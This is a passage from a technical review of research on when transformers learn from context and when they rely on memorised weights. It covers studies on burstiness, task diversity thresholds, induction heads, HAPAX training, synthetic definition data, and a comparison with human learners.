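For ten labels, that is 0.21 after 100 encounters and 0.004 after 10,000. The in-context predictor needs no earlier encounters with an item, but irrelevant labels in the context keep its error above a minimum level. The network should therefore use memory for common items and context for rare ones. As training continues, the network encounters even rare items often enough to use memory for them too, and ICL fades.

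Small transformers mostly behaved this way. ICL disappeared sooner for common classes than for rare ones, so for a while the network had both abilities. Stronger input noise made the classes harder to memorise, and ICL then persisted. When only a few of the four context examples were relevant, the network did not learn ICL, which fits the 2022 result on burstiness. On Omniglot, with 20 common and 1,603 rare classes, ICL appeared on the rare classes and then faded.

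Bryan Chan and colleagues concluded that the data's distribution matters only through its effect on how learnable the data is. This is more a refinement of the 2022 account than a rival to it, because burstiness and rarity are among the factors that make one strategy easier to learn than the other.

The gate model conflicts with Nguyen and Reddy's model over how the two strategies compete. In the gate model, each predictor learns from its own errors, so the one that ends up more accurate prevails, whereas in Nguyen and Reddy's model the two parts share a single error, so the one that gets ahead early can stop the other from developing. The bimodal runs near the threshold support the shared error, at least in that task. Bryan Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the gate model also does not explain why ICL fades when both strategies could in principle do equally well.

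### Loss against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, tried to predict the choice without modelling circuits at all. They studied regression, classification and a task of estimating the mix of balls in an urn. In each, they defined a memorising predictor that knows only the training tasks and a generalising predictor that knows the distribution behind them. For regression, these are dMMSE and ridge. They then treated the trained network as a weighted average of the two, with weights given by

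log-odds of memorising = γt^(1−a)ΔL − ΔC

Here t is the number of training steps, ΔL is the memorising predictor's advantage in training loss, and ΔC is its extra complexity. The constants γ and *a* describe how efficiently the network learns from data, and a third constant sets how heavily complexity counts. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing each predictor's code and data.

Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the network generalises. The loss term grows with t, so the network later switches to memorising, and ICL fades. With more tasks, the memorising predictor has more to store and a smaller advantage in loss, so the switch happens later. The predicted delay grows faster than the number of tasks.

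With three fitted constants for each setting, the formula closely matched the networks' outputs over a wide range of training times and numbers of tasks. For regression, the mean R² was 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. Wider networks memorised more, which agrees with the effect of size on the small regression model. The complexity measure is less secure, because in three of the classification conditions the researchers had to multiply the code size of the generalising predictor by five to get a good fit.

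On this account, ICL fades even without a penalty on the weights, whereas in Nguyen and Reddy's model it fades only with such a penalty on the attention layer. The difference may come from the data. Nguyen and Reddy put an exact copy of the query in the context, so ICL could become almost perfect and memorising could add little. Wurgaft and colleagues used noisy copies in their classification task, so memorising still had an advantage.

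They also dispute what happens above the task diversity threshold. In regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, their networks moved closer to both the memorising predictor and ridge, but approached the memorising one faster. They present this as a refutation of the claim that more training only brings such networks closer to ridge. But the distance to ridge was still shrinking at the end of the 100,000 training steps, which is consistent with what Raventós and colleagues had reported. The result casts doubt on whether that trend would last with longer training. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) reproduces the original contrast, with test loss rising during training when tasks are few and falling steadily when they are many.

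### Two thresholds with different causes

More recent work suggests that learning speed and capacity both matter, at different numbers of tasks. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from K Markov chains, random processes whose next state depends only on the current one. A network can generalise by using an induction head to count which states followed the current state earlier in the sequence, or it can identify which of the K chains produced the sequence and recall that chain's probabilities.

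With fewer than about 94 chains, the network memorised without forming an induction head. To test whether learning speed set this threshold, the researchers slowed the learning of the induction head without changing the architecture, and the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorising by telling the network which chain it was seeing, the threshold rose tenfold.

Above 94 chains, the network generalised first and memorised later. The delay grew so steeply with the number of chains that, by extrapolation, it would become infinite at about 7,000. A separate estimate, based on the share of chains the network had memorised, gave about 5,000. The network's capacity seems to set this upper limit on memorisation. In a reduced model of the memorising circuit, removing one layer from the part that turns a chain's identity into predictions cut the limit by a factor of ten.

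The threshold in regression looks more like this upper limit, because networks just below it also generalised first and memorised later. That would explain why enlarging the small model raised the threshold. It would also mean that Raventós and colleagues were right that the change lasts, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues expect networks to memorise eventually in all the settings they examined. But Gibson and colleagues did not study regression, and they extrapolated their upper limit from finite runs.

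### Heavy-tailed task distributions

The regression studies above drew their tasks from a normal distribution, in which extreme tasks are very rare. Azizian and Hasan (2025), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, asked what happens with heavier tails, where extreme tasks are more common. They proved that after T examples, the error in identifying a task is at most roughly proportional to

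log(1/π(w))/T

where π(w) is the density of the training distribution at that task. For a distant task, this penalty grows with the square of the distance under a normal distribution, but only with its logarithm under a heavy-tailed Student's t-distribution. Heavy tails have a cost, however, because the network then needs more training tasks to generalise reliably.

Experiments on regression agreed with both predictions. With unlimited training tasks, the normal distribution gave the lowest error on test tasks near the centre, and heavy-tailed distributions did better on distant ones. With few training tasks, the advantage of heavy tails disappeared.

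Azizian and Hasan connect this trade-off to the 2022 results, which they summarise as showing that heavier tails improve ICL up to a point. That summary is inaccurate, because ICL was strongest with no skew, and moderate skew only allowed IWL to coexist with it. The tails in the regression study also describe how far a task lies from the typical one, whereas a Zipfian distribution describes how often each class recurs. A class can be rare without being unusual in any other way, so the theorem does not explain why a Zipf exponent near 1 worked best.

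## Tests in language models and other natural data

The networks described so far were mostly small, and researchers controlled the statistics of their training data. Ordinary text is harder to control because its repetitions are mixed up with grammar, topic and facts about the world, and a language model might learn to use its context from any of these. To find out how much of this learning burstiness explains, some researchers altered the text that language models train on, or the training signal the models get from it. Others used the 2022 findings to design training data for video and games.

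### How often text repeats, and how reliably

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, split burstiness into two quantities. Frequency is the share of tokens (words or word fragments) that have already occurred in the same context. Reliability is the share of these recurrences after which the next token is also the same as before. Take the sequence

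A B C D E F A B E F

The last four tokens all appeared earlier, so the frequency is 0.4. B follows A again and F follows E again, but C does not follow the second B, and A does not follow the second F. The reliability is therefore 0.5. An induction head copies what followed the earlier occurrence, so it helps only if repetition is reliable. In the 2022 experiments, a recurring class always had the same label, but a recurring word in a text may be followed by a different word each time.

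Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 language models, each on a different combination of the two values. The models had two layers and 50 million parameters, and processed 64 tokens at a time. A program generated their training text, reproducing the patterns of which tokens follow each other on web pages and enforcing the chosen values in the second half of each sequence.

Reliability mattered more than frequency. At a reliability of 0.1, no induction heads formed, however often tokens recurred. At a frequency of 0.1, they formed once reliability reached 0.3. A frequency of 0.1 with a reliability of 0.9 gives exactly as many repeated pairs as the reverse, but only the first combination produced induction heads. The researchers fitted a boundary to the results:

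reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

By this formula, induction heads need a reliability of about 0.89 if 1% of tokens are recurrences, 0.37 if 10% are, and 0.16 if 90% are. The exact values may not hold for real text. Aoyama and colleagues guessed from models trained on ordinary web pages that the threshold lies at a frequency of 0.1 to 0.2 and a reliability of 0.1 to 0.15, well below the fitted curve.

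They also compared Zipfian, uniform and normal distributions of token frequencies in fully artificial data. The distribution mattered only near the boundary, where induction heads formed only if it was Zipfian and the tokens also fell into categories that behaved alike. A skewed distribution therefore seems to influence induction heads only slightly.

With real web text, the researchers varied the share of 64-token passages that contained a repeated pair. More repetition produced stronger induction heads but had no clear effect on when they began to form, whereas Zucchet and colleagues had found that repetition makes the ability appear sooner. The timing depended on the batch size B (the number of sequences per training step) and the context length C. The number of training tokens needed was proportional to

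B^0.63 × C^0.38

This held for 35 models with 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters, including six existing models that the researchers measured but did not train. Model size made no difference. Doubling the context length raises the number of tokens needed by about 30% but cuts the number of training steps by about 35%, because each step covers more text. In the artificial recall tasks, longer contexts had only caused delay. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that longer stretches of real text also contain more repetition, which offsets the greater difficulty of finding the right token.

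### Removing the reward for copying

Induction heads explain copying, but language models also use examples in ways that copying doesn't explain. Olsson and colleagues had suggested that the sudden formation of induction heads marks the start of a wide range of ICL abilities. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* by training a model in a way that did little to encourage copying.

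Şahin and colleagues call their method HAPAX, after *hapax legomenon*, the term for a word that occurs only once in a text. The model reads ordinary text, but a token does not count towards the training loss if it completes a pair of tokens that has already appeared in the context. This excluded 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens from the loss. A stricter version also excluded tokens that completed a pair similar to an earlier one, which raised the share to 52.5%. They compared their main models, which had one billion parameters, with a model trained in the ordinary way on the same text.

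To test copying, the researchers showed the models a string of random tokens, repeated it without its last token, and asked for that token. Accuracy was 66% lower with HAPAX than with ordinary training, and 89% lower with the stricter version. In a control run, the model ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, the control model copied correctly 93.5% of the time, the ordinary model 93.7%, and the HAPAX model 13.3%. So HAPAX reduced copying because of which tokens the model ignored, not how many.

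The researchers then tried 34 "abstractive" tasks, in which the model must produce an answer instead of finding it in the prompt. For example, the prompt might pair Greece with Athens and China with Beijing, then ask about Egypt. With five examples per prompt, average accuracy was 19.5% for HAPAX and 20.6% for the ordinary model. But in some tasks the right answer often appeared among the examples. When the researchers excluded such examples, HAPAX scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. The difference was largest on three tasks that used whole sentences, where the ordinary model fell from 39.2% to 4.7%, apparently because much of its earlier success came from copying.

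On the standard prompts, the stricter version did worse than the ordinary model on 17 of the 24 tasks where the difference was significant. With the answers excluded, it did better on 16 of 26. A comparison at 2.8 billion parameters gave results similar to those of the main comparison.

This is strong evidence against the idea that all ICL develops from copying repeated text. The abstractive abilities appeared at about the same point in training as in the ordinary model, but without the sudden rise of induction heads. Only one of the 128 attention heads ever scored high for matching repeated text, compared with 12 in the ordinary model.

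HAPAX is much weaker evidence against the 2022 findings. The 2022 test of in-context learning measured a form of copying, an ability that HAPAX damaged. The repeated text also stayed in the input, where the model could still use it to predict other words. Single words that recurred alongside different words still counted towards the loss, so the training signal remained partly bursty.

The abstractive tasks also test a different ability from the 2022 test. To answer that the capital of Egypt is Cairo, a model must have already learned that fact, because examples such as Athens and Beijing only show which relation to apply. This is closer to what the dMMSE predictor does in the regression studies, where it uses examples to choose among stored tasks, than to learning an arbitrary new label.

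### Practice in using definitions

Passages that define a term and then use it are another plausible source of ICL. They are bursty because the term recurs, and the definition should help a reader with what follows. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether such passages teach a model to apply definitions.

Their test uses made-up words with endings. A prompt might define -or as "big", -um as "one" and -nak as "many", and give *zud-or-um* as the word for one big *zud*. The model must then give the word for many big *wugs*. Applying the definitions gives *wug-or-nak*, while copying the ending of the closest example gives *wug-or-um*. The endings change with every prompt, so the model can't rely on memorized ones.

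Yang and colleagues first tested 17 existing models without further training. Six strongly preferred the copied answer, eight strongly preferred the correct one, and three were in between. Size did not explain the difference, because the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model copied while a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model applied the definitions. Saved versions of OLMo-2-7B showed a gradual change during training. Between 336 billion and 630 billion training tokens, the words of the question came to influence the model's preference more than the closest example did. Its accuracy rose above chance only at about 1.5 trillion tokens.

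The researchers then continued training SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, replacing 3% of its training text with synthetic documents that defined endings and asked for combinations of them. At the start, the copied answer received 82% of the probability the model assigned to the two candidate answers. After 50 million tokens, this share was near zero, and the model wrote the correct word in 56% of cases and in nearly all cases by the end. In a separate run, training on a billion more tokens with natural passages that defined a term and later used it worked no better than training on ordinary text.

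A likely reason is that a model can often predict the rest of a natural passage from grammar and general knowledge, without using the definition. The comparison is uneven, though, because the synthetic documents had the same format as the test and the natural passages did not. The benefit also seems mostly limited to that format. Yang and colleagues trained five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on synthetic documents of this kind, using small add-on sets of weights, and found no general improvement on outside tests of combining rules.

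Natural text did help once it contained questions. The researchers had a language model rewrite real passages as short exercises, each with a definition and a question that could be answered only by using the definition. After training on 57 million tokens of these exercises, SmolLM2 sorted texts into categories with made-up names more accurately than after training on the original passages, by 17.6 percentage points on one dataset, 17.2 on another and 3.7 on a third. The exercises made no difference on the test with word endings. For the sorting tasks, having to use the context during training evidently mattered more than having a definition in the text.

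### How similar the examples should be

In the 2022 image experiments, a bursty sequence contained other drawings of the query's character. Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling*, replaced those drawings with exact copies of the query image. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on Omniglot and three photograph datasets (CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 and a set of textures). Nine in ten sequences were bursty.

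Without exact copies, ICL appeared on Omniglot but not on the photographs. With exact copies, ICL appeared on all four datasets and was more stable, while IWL on the photographs was largely unaffected. One copy in the context was enough. The method also worked on recordings of the brain's electrical activity, where it let a model adapt to new datasets from a few examples.

Bratulić and colleagues explain that an induction head has two parts, one that matches items and one that links each label to its image. They say that the two parts depend on each other to develop, and that an exact copy of the query in the context makes matching trivial. Their result agrees with that of Singh and colleagues, whose networks kept their ICL when the context contained such a copy.

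They showed that one perfect match can do more for ICL than three imperfect ones, and they conclude that burstiness is not essential. But a sequence with one copy of the query is still bursty in the broad sense that an item recurs in it. In an earlier version of the paper, *What Matters for In-Context Learning* (2025), they also counted repetitions in three collections of text used to train language models. A stretch of 2,048 tokens contained, on average, more than ten repeated strings of ten tokens. Exact copies are therefore common in such text, but this doesn't show that language models owe their ICL to them.

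Exact copies are less useful in tasks that require more than copying. Raparthy, Hambro and colleagues (2023) adapted burstiness to computer games in *Generalization to New Sequential Decision Making Tasks with In-Context Learning*. They trained transformers on records of expert play and defined "trajectory burstiness" as the probability that a sequence contains at least two records from the same level of a game. The main models had 100 million parameters for MiniHack, a set of dungeon games, and 310 million for Procgen, a set of arcade-style games. The models trained on 12 games from a set and then had to play four new ones, given a few demonstrations.

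On MiniHack, more trajectory burstiness led to better play after one demonstration, and the best results came when every sequence was bursty. The models also learned better from games with some randomness, where the previous move was sometimes repeated. In fully predictable games, two expert records of the same level were identical, so a model could succeed in training by copying moves. Randomness made the records differ, which forced the model to generalise. During play, a model also faces situations that no demonstration covers, whereas the image task always provides the right label to copy.

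Raparthy and colleagues' method of putting records from the same level into the context did not always work. *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer* (2024) reports that it improved the baselines' performance, but that no model showed signs of improving through ICL on Procgen.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting In-Context Learning in Vision-Language Models for Videos*, used partial matches to the query instead of exact copies. They trained models to describe short videos of everyday actions, with 16 described videos as context. Half of these shared the query's verb and half shared its noun, but none shared both. For a video of someone cutting a carrot, the context might show other things being cut and other uses of carrots. The researchers then removed burstiness, the long tail of rare actions, and the variety of words for the same action, one at a time. All three contributed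 to ICL, to varying degrees.

Yu and colleagues shortened the tail by keeping only the 100 or 500 most common actions, which also reduced the number of different actions. The effects of rarity and variety are therefore hard to separate, as in the 2022 experiments. Their models also contained existing language models with fixed weights, one of which had 2.7 billion parameters. The study therefore shows how data can extend ICL to video, but it does not show how ICL first arises.

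Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrast Matters*, treated similarity as a matter of degree. They fine-tuned four language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters with examples in the context, mainly on translation, and varied how they chose the examples:

- **Random examples.** The models hardly benefited from a similar example at test time. When a very similar one was available, they did worse than models fine-tuned with no examples at all.
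- **Similar examples.** The models made good use of close matches, but in most settings they did worse when there were none. They also learned less of the task in their weights and were more prone to copying irrelevant answers.
- **A mixture.** Some contexts were random, some contained only similar examples, and some combined one example chosen for its similarity with several random ones. The researchers also added paraphrases of some inputs. These models were among the best at every level of similarity.

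The mixture provides contrast both between and within contexts, so a model has to distinguish relevant examples from irrelevant ones. The 2022 data had both kinds of contrast, but the share of bursty sequences measures only the first. Malu and colleagues started from models that were already capable of in-context learning, so their results concern how to preserve it.

### The same experiment with people

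Chan and colleagues had compared the two kinds of learning to two memory systems in the brain. They likened a network's weights to the neocortex, which learns slowly, and the context to the hippocampus, which holds recent associations. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2025), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, tested whether people respond to the training distribution as transformers do. They gave versions of the same task to 530 people and a set of two-layer transformers.

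People saw seven images and seven numbers arranged in a ring, with another copy of one of the images in the centre. The correct number was always three steps clockwise from the matching image in the ring. Nobody told them this rule, but they got feedback on whether each answer was right. They could discover the rule, which also works for new images, or memorise the number for each image. In the first experiment, four groups of 30 people trained on distributions with different Zipf exponents α. The table gives their accuracy after training for the lowest and highest α. Chance is about 10%.

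| Training distribution | New images, rule needed | Trained images, memory needed |
|---|---|---|
| All images equally common (α = 0) | 85.7% | 7.3% |
| Highly skewed (α = 4) | 17.0% | 97.4% |

The transformers showed the same pattern, and both groups switched strategy at around α = 1. Few learners acquired both strategies. Five of 127 people did well on both tests, and the few transformers that scored above chance on both were partly guessing among the numbers in view and had not found the rule. Chan and colleagues had found strong ICL and IWL together at α = 1, but these results show that a Zipfian distribution does not reliably produce both.

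Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield got better results with a different mixture, drawing some of the query images from an even distribution and the rest from a skewed one, so that learners saw a few images very often and many others rarely. Both people and transformers could then learn the rule and memorise the common images. People also benefited from seeing more varied examples early in training, but transformers did not.
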